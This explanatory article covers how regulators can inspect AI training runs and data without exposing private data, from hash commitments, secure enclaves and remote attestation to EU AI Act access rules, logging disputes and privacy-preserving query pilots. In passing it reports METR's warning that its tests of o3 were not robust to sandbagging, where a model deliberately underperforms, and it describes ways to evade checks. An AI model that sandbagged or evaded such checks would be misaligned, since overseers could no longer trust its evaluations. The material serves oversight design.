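# How regulators can inspect AI computing without seeing private data

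## What an inspection must prove and what it could expose

An inspection of AI computing checks whether a company or state body has followed the rules on how it trains and runs AI systems. The rules might require it to report its largest training projects, or forbid it to train on certain data. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, distinguishes domestic oversight, where a government checks the companies within its borders, from international oversight, where other states or an international body do the checking. In both cases, the evidence is in files that their owner has good reason to keep private.

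The regulator, or an expert acting for it, inspects the developer and must be convinced that the developer kept the rule. Computer scientists call the developer the "prover" and the inspector the "verifier". A third group, the people whose conversations, medical histories and other personal data are on the developer's machines, takes no part in the inspection.

An inspector who only visited the building would see very little private data but could also prove very little. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a person standing in the same room as a computer learns essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. To find out what the computer is doing, a person or a machine has to read the data.

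### Chips, training runs and an invented case

A large AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them. Training starts with roughly random weights. Chips run a batch of text through the model, measure how badly it predicts each next word, shift the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat with the next batch. These chips are accelerators, processors built to do enormous numbers of additions and multiplications at once. Shavit describes hundreds or thousands of them working for weeks or months and updating the weights thousands or millions of times. The whole process is called a training run, and its size is usually measured by the total number of additions and multiplications, or operations.

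A hypothetical developer has 100,000 accelerators comparable to Nvidia's H100. It must report every training run above about 10^26 operations and keep a listed set of medical records out of its training data. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, the whole fleet does 4 × 10^19 operations a second. At that rate it reaches the reporting threshold in about 29 days and could complete about twelve such runs a year. A tenth of the fleet could finish one in under ten months while the rest did ordinary, declared work.

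The regulator has two questions to answer. Did the developer report every large run? Did it keep the medical records out?

The operation count reported for a training run depends on things developers like to hide. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and then by six. A model with a trillion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens, comes to about 10^26. To confirm a reported count, an inspector therefore has to learn something about the size of the model and its data. Even an accurate report about one run is no evidence about runs the developer left out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the work into checking that declared computing followed the rules and checking that there was no large-scale undeclared computing. If both hold, all large-scale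 use complied. The second check requires the inspector to account for the chips' time as well as read the developer's paperwork.

Accounting for chip time will not reveal whether a developer trained a model on the medical records. If there are ten thousand records of a thousand tokens each, they make up less than a millionth of the training text, and the fleet would need only about a second and a half to train the trillion-weight model on them once. Baker and colleagues say their methods should cover a rule about 90 per cent of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because a developer could break the stricter rule with very little computing. To check for the medical records, the inspector must therefore search the training data itself, which is among the things people most want to protect.

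### Whose secrets are at stake

The developer's most valuable secret is probably the model's weights. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone who stole them would have the model without paying to train it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) adds a security reason for guarding the weights, because a thief could use the model to cause harm.

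Code and design matter nearly as much. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months, so a rival who reads the code may save considerable time and hardware. Training data cost money to assemble and may contain private material or content from the company's other services that privacy law forbids it to share. Bucknall and colleagues add that a developer may also keep its data sets closed to protect itself from copyright claims or to hide that it mishandled data. An inspector will encounter both legitimate and self-serving secrecy and can't easily tell them apart from outside.

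For users, the nearest precedent is a copyright lawsuit. The New York Times and other plaintiffs sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and sought its logs as evidence. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang ordered the company to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025). That duty ended on 26 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025).

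Wang also ordered the company to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that a district judge upheld the order in January 2026, along with her refusal to let OpenAI search the sample itself and produce conversations from it. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards she relied on, which were reducing the sample from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, removing identifying details, and restricting what the parties may do with the logs through a protective order. In March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), she ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected texts. Limiting the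 size of one sample is a weaker safeguard if the next order can be four times as large.

OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, objected that the plaintiffs would gain access to millions of conversations unrelated to the case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* quotes a letter in which the company compared the order with one that required its competitor Anthropic to produce 5 million single prompts with their answers. OpenAI, however, had to produce whole conversations. As a defendant, OpenAI has its own reasons to resist disclosure, but its point seems right, because removing a name from a long conversation about an illness, a divorce and an employer doesn't make the speaker hard to recognise.

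An inspection could also expose state secrets. Harack (2026) writes in *AI Verification* that states fear rivals will find and exploit weaknesses in their industrial or military systems. Baker and colleagues regard the location and ownership of AI chips as less sensitive than what the chips compute, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that hardware for monitoring the largest models could also be used to spy on people who use AI chips for legitimate purposes.

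Finally, an inspection can expose the inspector's own secrets. A test of whether a model can help to build a biological weapon may contain knowledge about biological weapons, as Harack observes. A developer that knows the test can also prepare for it. Bucknall and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose cars carried software that recognised the official emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure. An AI developer would have little need for such software, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout. In the invented case, the inspector's test material is the list of medical records, so the inspector has to bring the data that the rule is meant to protect.

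### A true answer, and nothing else taken

An inspector might report that a hospital's medical records were not in a developer's training data. The hospital may still wonder whether the developer fooled the inspector, and the developer and its users may wonder what else the inspector copied.

Nuclear arms control calls these two concerns authentication and certification. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) describes a host country that declares something about a warhead and a monitoring country that checks the declaration with an instrument. Authentication gives the monitoring country confidence that the instrument's readings are true. Certification gives the host confidence that the instrument reveals nothing beyond the agreed answer. Jay Brotz's *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification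 Systems* combines the two into a requirement that the equipment do what the parties agreed and nothing more.

A measure that helps with certification, which assures the developer that an inspection won't expose private data, can ruin authentication, which assures the inspector that the result is reliable. Suppose the developer may read the inspector's search program and the list of medical records before the search. The developer can then check that the program doesn't copy weights or users' conversations. But it also learns that the program looks for, say, fifty identical words in a row, and it can change every fortieth word of the records in its training data. The search then finds nothing, even though the model has still learned what is in the records. Baker and colleagues describe the same trade-off and suggest a partial solution, in which the test questions stay hidden but the developer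 can confirm that the program can output only "pass" or "fail" and cannot read individual weights at will.

The conflict over hardware is just as sharp. MacArthur and colleagues expect each side to insist on being the last to examine the instrument in private, because whoever goes last could also tamper with it. Even an information barrier, equipment that hides a secret measurement and shows the inspector only a permitted result, protects the host so well that it can leave the inspector with no evidence.

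MacArthur and colleagues also note that the host demands total confidence while the monitoring country settles for "appropriate" confidence. To offset this imbalance, they rely on the host being the inspector on the next visit and on either country being able to veto the instrument's design. But a company will never inspect its own regulator, and it may have no veto if the law compels the inspection. Outside tests of AI models are currently voluntary, and Bucknall and colleagues observe that a developer can refuse terms it dislikes. They worry that a badly drafted legal duty could shift too much power away from the developer and compromise the model's security.

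A larger difference is that many of the secrets in an AI inspection belong to patients and users, whereas in a warhead inspection the host owns the secret. Patients and users can't send an engineer to examine the equipment, so certification that satisfies only the developer gives them no added assurance that their data will stay private.

Patients are usually offered a promise that the inspector will keep their data secret, backed by legal penalties for a breach. The inspector may well keep that promise, but a patient couldn't tell from the original file, because copying leaves it unchanged. Outside testers of AI models already face this problem in reverse when they send confidential questions to a model on the developer's own servers. Some developers offer a setting under which they retain no data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that a tester could verify that the developer honours it.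 They report that the makers of some benchmarks keep their fully private questions off such servers for that reason. A promise can also fail even if the person who made it intends to keep it. A court order overrode OpenAI's practice of deleting conversations on request, and users who had pressed "delete" had no say in it.

Harack proposes having code do as much of the inspection as possible. Unlike a human inspector, who remembers what he sees, a program can run without storing or sending anything that the check doesn't need, and all sides can read it line by line beforehand. They then need some assurance that the program they read is the one that ran, and that it read the right data.

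### Commitments, secure enclaves and remote attestation

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, which is 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one digit in one patient's record produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its string, or to make a second file with the same string.

A developer can commit to a file's content without revealing it by giving the regulator a hash, a string that serves as the file's fingerprint. Suppose a hypothetical developer hashes its training data in March and gives the regulator the string. In September, the inspector's program reads the data inside a protected computer and hashes it again. If the developer has deleted medical records from the data since March, the two strings will differ. Short or guessable content needs extra protection, because someone who suspects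 that a line reads "Jane Doe, diabetes" can hash that guess and compare. The owner therefore mixes a long random number into the data before hashing and keeps the number secret until the check.

A commitment proves that a file hasn't changed since the developer committed to it, but not that the developer was truthful about what the file was. The developer could have committed to a clean data set and trained on a dirty one, so researchers want the hardware itself to produce the fingerprints. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose taps on every wire that carries information into or out of a data centre. The taps hash the traffic, and an auditor can later demand the data behind any hash. In Shavit's protocol, the chips record occasional snapshots of the weights for comparison with the developer's stored record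 of the training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of such on-chip logging as medium and estimates that it is one to five years away.

A secure enclave is designed to let a program read the data without exposing them. It is a part of a processor that the hardware isolates, so that even the machine's operator should be unable to see inside. Baker and colleagues describe how this technique, called confidential computing, is meant to work. The parties examine a program and agree on it. Each then sends in its data in encrypted form, and only that program on that hardware can unlock them. The hardware runs the program and signs the result. In the invented case, the developer's training data and the inspector's list of medical records both go in, and the only output is "no matches", so neither party sees the other's data.

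Remote attestation lets an inspector check from a distance which program a chip has loaded. The chip holds a secret signing key that its owner cannot read. When a program loads, the chip hashes it and signs the hash. The inspector compares the signed hash with that of the program everyone approved, and releases the key to the list only if they match. If somebody at the data centre has added one line that saves medical records to disk, the hashes will differ and the inspector will withhold the key. Attestation only identifies the program, so people still have to read it carefully beforehand to check that it is harmless.

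Some of this technology is already on sale. Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips support confidential computing, and Harack reports a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran mutually inspected code on data they kept private from one another. He thinks the technology is good enough for commercial models, but he would not trust it with state secrets, because its makers did not design it to withstand a determined great power. Baker and colleagues are more cautious and expect that skilled attackers could break into the current versions.

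## What regulators may demand and which secrecy duties bind them

Inspectors need access before they can use a secure enclave or any other tool. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law on AI systems and the models underneath them, gives one regulator, the AI Office, the right to demand access to general-purpose models. These models can do many kinds of task, and they include the models behind chatbots. The AI Office is a department of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

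The law lets a few officials and experts see the developer's secrets and forbids them to pass the secrets on. This arrangement, which lawyers call qualified transparency, depends on trusting those people to comply. Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, examines how the AI Act applies it to high-risk systems.

### What the Commission may ask to see

According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether the developer has met its obligations under the act, if the information the office has already requested is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, which the most capable models could pose across the EU. A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing. Before requesting access, the office may discuss the developer's own tests and safeguards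 with it.

PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

Article 92 mentions only interfaces, source code and "further appropriate technical means and tools". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) fills in the rest. Access may include:

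- interfaces through which the inspector sends the model questions and reads its answers
- internal access and source code
- the weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the state of the system while using the model
- every level of access that the developer's own employees have

The list is open-ended, but the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". The developer must also ensure that no technical restriction materially impedes the work.

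Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, defends this breadth on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. He cites METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR examined OpenAI's o3 in 2025 and warned that its own tests were "not robust to sandbagging", which is when a model deliberately does worse than it can. An inspector who sees only a model's answers may be unable to tell whether it is weak or holding back.

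BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wants model weights removed from the list of what regulators may demand. It argues that anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model for other purposes, and that governments with weaker security could make the same demand. It proposes that inspectors instead use controlled interfaces with audit trails, joint tests, or secure environments that leave the weights in the developer's custody.

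The two positions are closer than they look. The regulation allows access to weights but never requires a copy to leave the developer's building, and each decision must set the conditions of access. The Commission could therefore agree to examine the weights inside the kind of secure environment that BSA prefers, though it is not obliged to.

The invented case shows a different weakness. Article 92 gives access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", but the regulator's two questions are about training runs and training data. The list names the infrastructure that hosts the model, which may not be the machines that trained it, and it doesn't name training data. Employee-level access could well cover both, since some employees work with them every day, but a developer could dispute this. An undeclared model is harder still, because an inspector has to know that a model exists before asking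 for access to it.

### Who must keep the secrets

Article 78 of the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, requires everyone who applies the Act to keep what they learn confidential. It specifically protects trade secrets, source code, and public and national security. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary", and they must secure it and delete it as soon as they no longer need it.

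The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, and the same duties of security and deletion apply to them. Experts are also bound by Article 339 of the EU's founding treaty, which requires EU officials to keep professional secrets even after they leave their posts. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether that person has, or can use, proper security procedures. It must also check whether the expert shares ownership, staff or resources with any AI provider, and review contracts between them from at least the previous 12 months. The expert must declare any interests and remain independent throughout the appointment. A developer that distrusts the choice may send reasoned observations but cannot veto it. The Commission may dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential information.

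All of these rules concern how people behave. An expert "commits" to keep data secure, and the Commission "assesses" his procedures. His signed undertaking does not establish that he will comply, and no article requires him to show that he took only the data he needed or to prove afterwards that he deleted it.

Secrets can also leak later, if an evaluation leads to a case. If the Commission intends to fine a developer, it sends its preliminary findings, and the developer may then ask to see the evidence. That evidence may also contain other companies' secrets, for instance in documents from a competitor or a business that complained. The regulation therefore sets two levels of access. The developer receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts blacked out. A limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the documents on the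 file in full.

Those outsiders can't be employees of the developer. They may use the documents only for the case or related proceedings, and they may not show them to anyone who hasn't signed the terms of disclosure. The Commission can require them to read the documents at its premises. If one of them takes a job with the developer or a competitor during the investigation or within three years after it ends, that person must tell the Commission and give an assurance that they no longer have access to the documents. In exceptional cases, the Commission may withhold a document even from this group, and it gives nobody access to its own internal documents.

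These terms are stricter than many ordinary confidentiality agreements, but they work the same way. They can stop a lawyer from taking a file to his next job, but not from remembering its contents.

Patients and users are in a weaker position than companies under this procedure. If the Commission intends to disclose something that a person or company has claimed as confidential, it must tell whoever made the claim and allow one week for objections. For a user's conversation, the developer will usually have made the claim. The user normally won't know that the conversation is in the Commission's file, so she can't object.

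### The dispute over logs

A log is a running record of who used a computer, when, and what they did. Article 2(3) of the regulation allows the Commission to make a developer disable "any logging measures that could track or record" the Commission's access to a model, but only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require.

The clause protects the inspector's tests, because a developer that read the test questions in its log could train the model to refuse them within days. Uuk calls the clause "welcome and proportionate" for this reason.

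But the log is also the developer's evidence of what the inspector took. BSA objects that without it a developer can't verify that the inspector used source code, weights or infrastructure only for the stated purpose. It adds that Article 92 doesn't mention such a power. CCIA Europe (2026), which represents computer, communications and internet companies, points to a conflict within the AI Act. Article 55(1)(d) requires developers of models with systemic risk to keep them adequately secure, which is difficult without logs. Data-protection authorities, cybersecurity agencies and financial regulators may also expect developers to keep these logs.

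The legal objection has some force, because an implementing regulation can't override the act it implements. A court would probably try to reconcile the two by reading the words "to the extent necessary" narrowly. The practical objection seems stronger, because the Commission has as much reason as the developer to want a record. If an inspector had employee-level access for two weeks with the logs off, and a newspaper printed a user's conversation from the developer's servers six months later, neither side could prove whether the inspector took it. A thief who broke in during those two weeks would also have left less evidence.

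Much of the conflict comes from treating all logs alike. Protecting the test means keeping its questions and answers from the developer, but the developer needs only a count of how much data left the building to detect theft of the weights. A meter on the outgoing line would reveal a two-terabyte copy without recording any questions. It would miss a single patient's record, which is only a few kilobytes and could go unnoticed among the inspector's ordinary results. Detecting that leak requires a full record of what went out, held by someone other than the developer.

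To keep such a record, BSA proposed a logging protocol that both sides agree on, and CCIA Europe proposed controlled test environments that leave logging on. An independent body could, for example, hold an encrypted log that the developer may read only after the inspector has retired the test questions. The regulation permits such an arrangement but doesn't require it, and it doesn't require the Commission to keep its own log.

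### What the consultation changed

The Commission published its draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. PPC Land quotes the draft clause, under which a developer might have had to "disable and remove" its logging. The final text, adopted on 20 July, drops "and remove" but keeps the rest of the clause, so a developer can presumably leave the software in place and switch it back on afterwards.

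| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of the Commission's access | Developer may have to disable and remove them | Developer may have to disable them |
| Limit on access | BSA found no test linking access to purpose | Access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives |
| Employee-level access | On the list | On the list, which is now expressly open-ended |
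| Developer's objection to an expert | CCIA Europe found no formal route | Developer may send reasoned observations |
| Expert's declaration of interests | Uuk found no requirement | Required |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |

Companies won more on procedure than on access. CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks to answer preliminary findings and got three weeks. It had also complained that the draft disregarded the security and deletion duties in Article 78(2), and the final text applies those duties to experts. But the final text still lists weights, source code and employee-level access. PPC Land reports that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, had called employee-level access an inconsistent standard because it depends on how each company arranges permissions. The association wanted access that was "necessary and proportionate",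 but the Commission chose the looser word "appropriate".

The Future of Life Institute won its requests for declarations of interest and a power to dismiss experts, but not Uuk's request for a public summary of findings after each evaluation. Without that summary, users may never learn that an inspector examined a system holding their data.

The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). PPC Land reports that full enforcement begins in August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025. The rules are therefore too new to judge by their results.

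### Data-protection law also binds the inspector

Other laws protect personal data, which Article 78 doesn't list among the things it protects in particular. Article 2(7) of the AI Act, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces it, keeps EU data-protection law in force for personal data handled under the act, including by inspectors. National regulators and developers fall under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), while the Commission falls under Regulation 2018/1725, a similar law for EU institutions.

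Under both laws, a regulator needs a legal ground to handle personal data. A public authority will normally rely on its official task, so it doesn't need the patients' consent. Health data need a further justification, such as a substantial public interest laid down in law. The authority must also limit the data to what is necessary for its purpose, a principle called data minimisation.

In the invented case, the inspector can check the reported runs without reading any user's conversation, so he shouldn't ask for one. Searching for the medical records means going through training text that may be full of personal data, but he needs only the result. If a program can give him that result without showing him the text, reading the text himself would be hard to defend.

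Data protection law still applies to a search run inside a secure enclave, because "processing" personal data includes searching it automatically, even if no human reads it. The enclave does make it easier to argue that the inspector took no more data than he needed.

Data-protection law comes closer than Article 78 to requiring proof, because an authority must be able to show that it followed the rules. It also requires security measures that suit the risk, and gives encryption as an example. An authority usually meets these duties with written policies, risk assessments and records of its own work. A patient could complain to the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU institutions and could investigate. But neither law requires an inspector to use an enclave, attest the inspection software or let an outsider confirm that nothing else left the machine.

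### How Ireland supervises AI products

Ireland is the best place to see how European supervision works in practice. Many large technology companies have their European headquarters there, and the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads the enforcement of the GDPR against them. The DPC published a report on its work with AI developers on 24 September 2026. Legal 500's *DPC AI Insights Report* (2026), a legal summary, gives the main figures from that report.

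Between 2021 and 2025, the DPC engaged with companies on about 180 AI products and services, including language models, facial recognition and tools that estimate a user's age. Generative AI accounted for 79 per cent of this work. By 2025, AI made up a quarter of the DPC's supervision of large technology companies. *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, reports 498 engagements with multinational technology companies that year. If both figures cover the same companies, about 125 of those engagements concerned AI.

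The process is voluntary and mostly happens before a product's launch. The company sends the DPC its plans and its assessment of the risks to users, ideally at least eight weeks ahead. DPC staff study the documents, consult regulators in other EU countries and recommend changes, but they never certify that a product complies with the law. After a launch, the DPC may ask for a report, based on live data, on how well the safeguards work, and the company must then revise its risk assessment.

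Of the AI products launched in the EU in 2024 and 2025, 59 per cent had received recommendations. Companies delayed or cancelled nine launches between 2021 and 2025 after dealing with the DPC, while 95 per cent of engagements led to a launch that the DPC did not delay. That could be because most companies fixed problems early or because the DPC rarely found a problem serious enough to stop a product, and the figures don't show which.

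Besides making recommendations, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) can ask the High Court to suspend or prohibit the use of personal data if the danger is urgent, and it can open a formal inquiry. Two leading international technology companies face such an inquiry over the personal data associated with their AI models. These powers come from data-protection law. Irish legislation on supervision and enforcement of the AI Act is still to come, according to the DPC's *What is the DPC’s role to regulate Artificial Intelligence?*

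The Irish experience is good evidence that a regulator can influence many products while seeing very little private data, but poor evidence that it can catch a lie. This kind of supervision relies mainly on documents the company wrote, and even the reports after launch use data the company gathered. A developer that had trained on the forbidden medical records could leave them out of its risk assessment, and the regulator would have nothing to check the assessment against.

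### California relies on reports

California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, also relies on what developers disclose. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the invented case, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

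SB 53 lets a developer black out trade secrets and security-sensitive details in what it publishes, but the developer must explain why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The incident reports and risk summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The state's attorney general can seek penalties for violations, but SB 53 itself gives no official the right to examine weights, training data or chips. Under this law, inspection would pose little risk to the privacy of the invented developer's users, but the regulator would have no direct way to look for the medical records or an undeclared run.

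## Defining the question and limiting what the answer reveals

An inspector with the legal right to see weights, code and training data may not need to see any of them if the question is worded precisely enough. A program can check whether a listed record occurs in a data set and output only "yes" or "no", whereas an inspector asking whether a developer "trained responsibly" would have to read nearly everything the developer has.

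### Turning a rule into a test

*Compliance as a Trust Metric* (2026) splits a compliance rule into a trigger, which describes the events the rule covers, and a constraint, which describes what must be true of them. A program searches a log for events that match the trigger and checks whether each one meets the constraint. For the invented developer, the trigger is a training run of more than 10^26 operations, and the constraint is that the regulator's register contains a report of that run.

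The word "run" is hard to define. Suppose the developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, stops, and a month later continues from the saved weights with another 9 × 10^25. It could claim that these were two runs, each below the threshold. If the rule doesn't specify whether they count as one run or two, the inspector has to find out what the engineers intended, so he asks for their plans and messages, which contain far more than he needs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for processors that enforce rules on AI chips, addresses this by also counting operations that merge or further process earlier results. A legal drafter could do the same by counting the operations used to produce a run's starting weights toward that run's total.

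The test then needs only a short record of each job, with the number of operations, the chip-hours, and hashes of the weights at the start and end. The program matches the hashes to link each job to its predecessors, adds up the operations, and looks for the total in the register. The two jobs above come to 1.8 × 10^26, so the program prints "fail" without reading any weights or training text. The drafter still has to decide other questions, such as whether to count the computing that a second model used to write training text for the first.

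The records must also be complete, because a developer could finish a hidden run within a year using a tenth of its fleet. If the rule allowed only 1 per cent of chip time to go unexplained, the same run would take almost eight years. A second test therefore compares the chip-hours in the records with the fleet's total and reports only whether the gap is within the limit.

A developer could still record training as ordinary service to customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies running data centres already hold billing and usage data that can probably distinguish large-scale training from other work and show how much computing it used. The paper counts deliberate evasion among the unsolved problems. Baker and colleagues point out that an inspector can check that a developer refrained from some kind of training without checking that its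 other computing was correct. The inspector has to establish that a chip was serving customers, but doesn't need to know what they asked.

The rule about medical records needs equally careful wording. A ban on "sensitive health data" might cover a hospital file, a forum post about chemotherapy and a novel about a dying man, and someone would have to read borderline passages to decide whether they count. If the rule instead bans "the 10,000 records on this list", checking compliance requires only a search. The rule can define a match as, for example, any stretch of fifty words that agrees with a record in at least 45 places. This definition would catch a developer that changes every fortieth word, but not one that paraphrases the records.

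*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026), which uses machine-checkable rules to train AI agents, warns that a precise rule can still fail to capture what its author meant. In its experiments, 71 training attempts completed their task but broke a rule, and in 26 of those the rule had wrongly refused a legitimate action. The paper recommends trying the rules on legitimate cases first. For the medical search, that could mean running it on published case reports and blank hospital forms to see whether standard phrases trigger it.

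The developer should commit to its records before it sees the test, so that it can't edit them to evade it. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a system that signs hashes of the model, data set and training settings during training. In *OVIG* (2026), the parts to audit are chosen at random only after the trainer has committed to the record. But the developer can still prepare its next data set to evade a test it has already seen, so the inspector shouldn't keep using the same one.

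Finally, the answer needs a fixed form. The checking program in *Training Witnesses* (2026) can return only 0 or 1. A real inspection also needs a third result, "could not run", which a developer could exploit by crashing every search it expects not to pass. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) therefore requires that when a participant aborts one of its privacy-preserving audits, the others can identify who did it.

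### Approved queries

OpenMined's software, PySyft, lets an outsider put questions to data that he can't see. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe the general procedure, and EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, gives the details from its own trial. In an inspection it would go like this:

1. The developer supplies mock data, which have the same structure as the real data but invented content.
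2. The inspector writes his program and tests it on the mock data.
3. The developer reads the program and either approves it or asks for changes.
4. The program runs on the real data, which stay where they are.
5. The result stops at a release gate, where a reviewer checks that it contains only what the parties agreed. Then the inspector receives it.

EleutherAI and OpenMined tried this on a question much like the one about medical records. The evaluator searched more than 200,000 private training documents for three biological agents, chosen as fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous pathogens. The search gave more weight to words that are rare in other documents. It flagged about 60 documents, and EleutherAI inspected them before releasing a summary to the evaluator.

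The search was good enough for its goal, a yes/no answer on whether the agents appeared in the data. But it found only 79 per cent of the known documents on the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, 60 per cent of those on the virus RSV and 57 per cent of those on influenza. One hit is enough to answer "yes" when a data set contains dozens of relevant documents, but a "no" is unreliable when the data set might contain only a single patient's record, because the search can miss about four documents in ten.

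EleutherAI could calculate these rates only because it knew which documents were relevant. An inspector normally won't know this, so EleutherAI advises evaluators to measure how well a search program performs before they send it. For example, an inspector could hide invented patient records in public text and count how many the program finds. The trial also didn't show how an evaluator can be sure that the approved program ran on the promised data. Commitments and attestation are meant to provide that assurance.

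### The Christchurch Call pilots

The Christchurch Call is a coalition of more than 120 governments, online companies and civil society groups. It formed after the 2019 terrorist shootings in Christchurch, New Zealand, to tackle extremist content online. In 2023 it worked with OpenMined to let outside researchers study how LinkedIn and Dailymotion, a French video platform, recommend content.

Wagh, Stibler and colleagues (2025) report in *Private Map-Secure Reduce* that four researchers analysed 70 million LinkedIn feed events and 10 million Dailymotion recommendations without seeing the raw data. Dailymotion's staff reviewed each query by hand. LinkedIn required the researchers to add random noise to their results. LinkedIn's data managers also limited how much each query could reveal about users, according to OpenDP, a project that makes software for this purpose.

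The researchers found that Dailymotion's main algorithm handled 77 per cent of traffic and recommended videos with every level of violent and sexual content. Two smaller algorithms recommended only videos in the lower half of the scale. The top tenth of videos received 75 per cent of the main algorithm's recommendations, compared with 25 per cent for the top tenth of posts under LinkedIn's AI ranking. Beers and Toner add that Dailymotion's algorithms didn't disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

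The share of LinkedIn posts from fields such as technology, finance and law was two to three times those fields' share of American jobs. Wagh and colleagues present this as evidence that the method can uncover algorithmic bias, but it may only show who uses LinkedIn.

LinkedIn's mock data also caused trouble because they were small and tidy, while the real data had many extreme values. Programs that worked on the mock data ran into problems on the real data, and the researchers had to send further requests to learn what the real data were like. In an inspection, each extra request would mean another review and another answer that could leak information. More realistic mock data would reduce the number of requests but reveal more about the real data.

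OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* concludes that meaningful outside oversight is compatible with privacy. That seems right for companies that want to cooperate. Both platforms cooperated, and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, pledged $500,000 to support the research, according to OpenMined.

A developer with something to hide could refuse an awkward question. Beers and Toner note that, in every deployment before they wrote, OpenMined's procedure let the system's owner approve or deny each question. They want legislation as a backstop and cite a proposed American law, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would require social media companies to give internal information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted.

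OpenMined is also developing a way for researchers to keep their code private. That would stop a developer from rejecting a program because it dislikes the question, but it would also stop the developer from spotting a program that copies user data. A compulsory inspection could instead let the developer object only if a program reveals more than the agreed answer. The developer would have to give its reasons in writing within, say, ten days, and a referee employed by neither side would decide.

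### How much an answer can carry

A yes/no answer reveals at most one bit of information. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights contains 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Even if every answer revealed one bit of the weights, an inspector who asked a hundred questions a day would need more than 400 million years to copy the model.

This reassurance depends on the output containing only verdicts. A comment field or a detailed error message can carry hidden data, so the release gate should reject any output that isn't in the fixed form.

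If the inspector needs longer results, the developer can limit the speed of the outgoing line. Sending out the weights would take about 185 days at 1 megabit a second and about 500 years at 1 kilobit a second. A thief could cut these times to about 46 days and 127 years by rounding each weight to four bits, which often leaves a usable model.

A slow line protects patients much less. At 1 kilobit a second, a four-kilobyte record would leave in about half a minute, and all 10,000 records in under four days.

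A yes-or-no answer can harm a patient if the question is "Does this HIV clinic's file include Jane Doe?" An inspector who doesn't start with a name could still find one matching record among 10,000 in 14 questions by repeatedly asking which half of the remaining list contains a match. Lycklama and colleagues therefore promise secrecy for everything except what people can infer from an audit's output. Their system answers only valid requests from a permitted set, and they advise choosing that set carefully.

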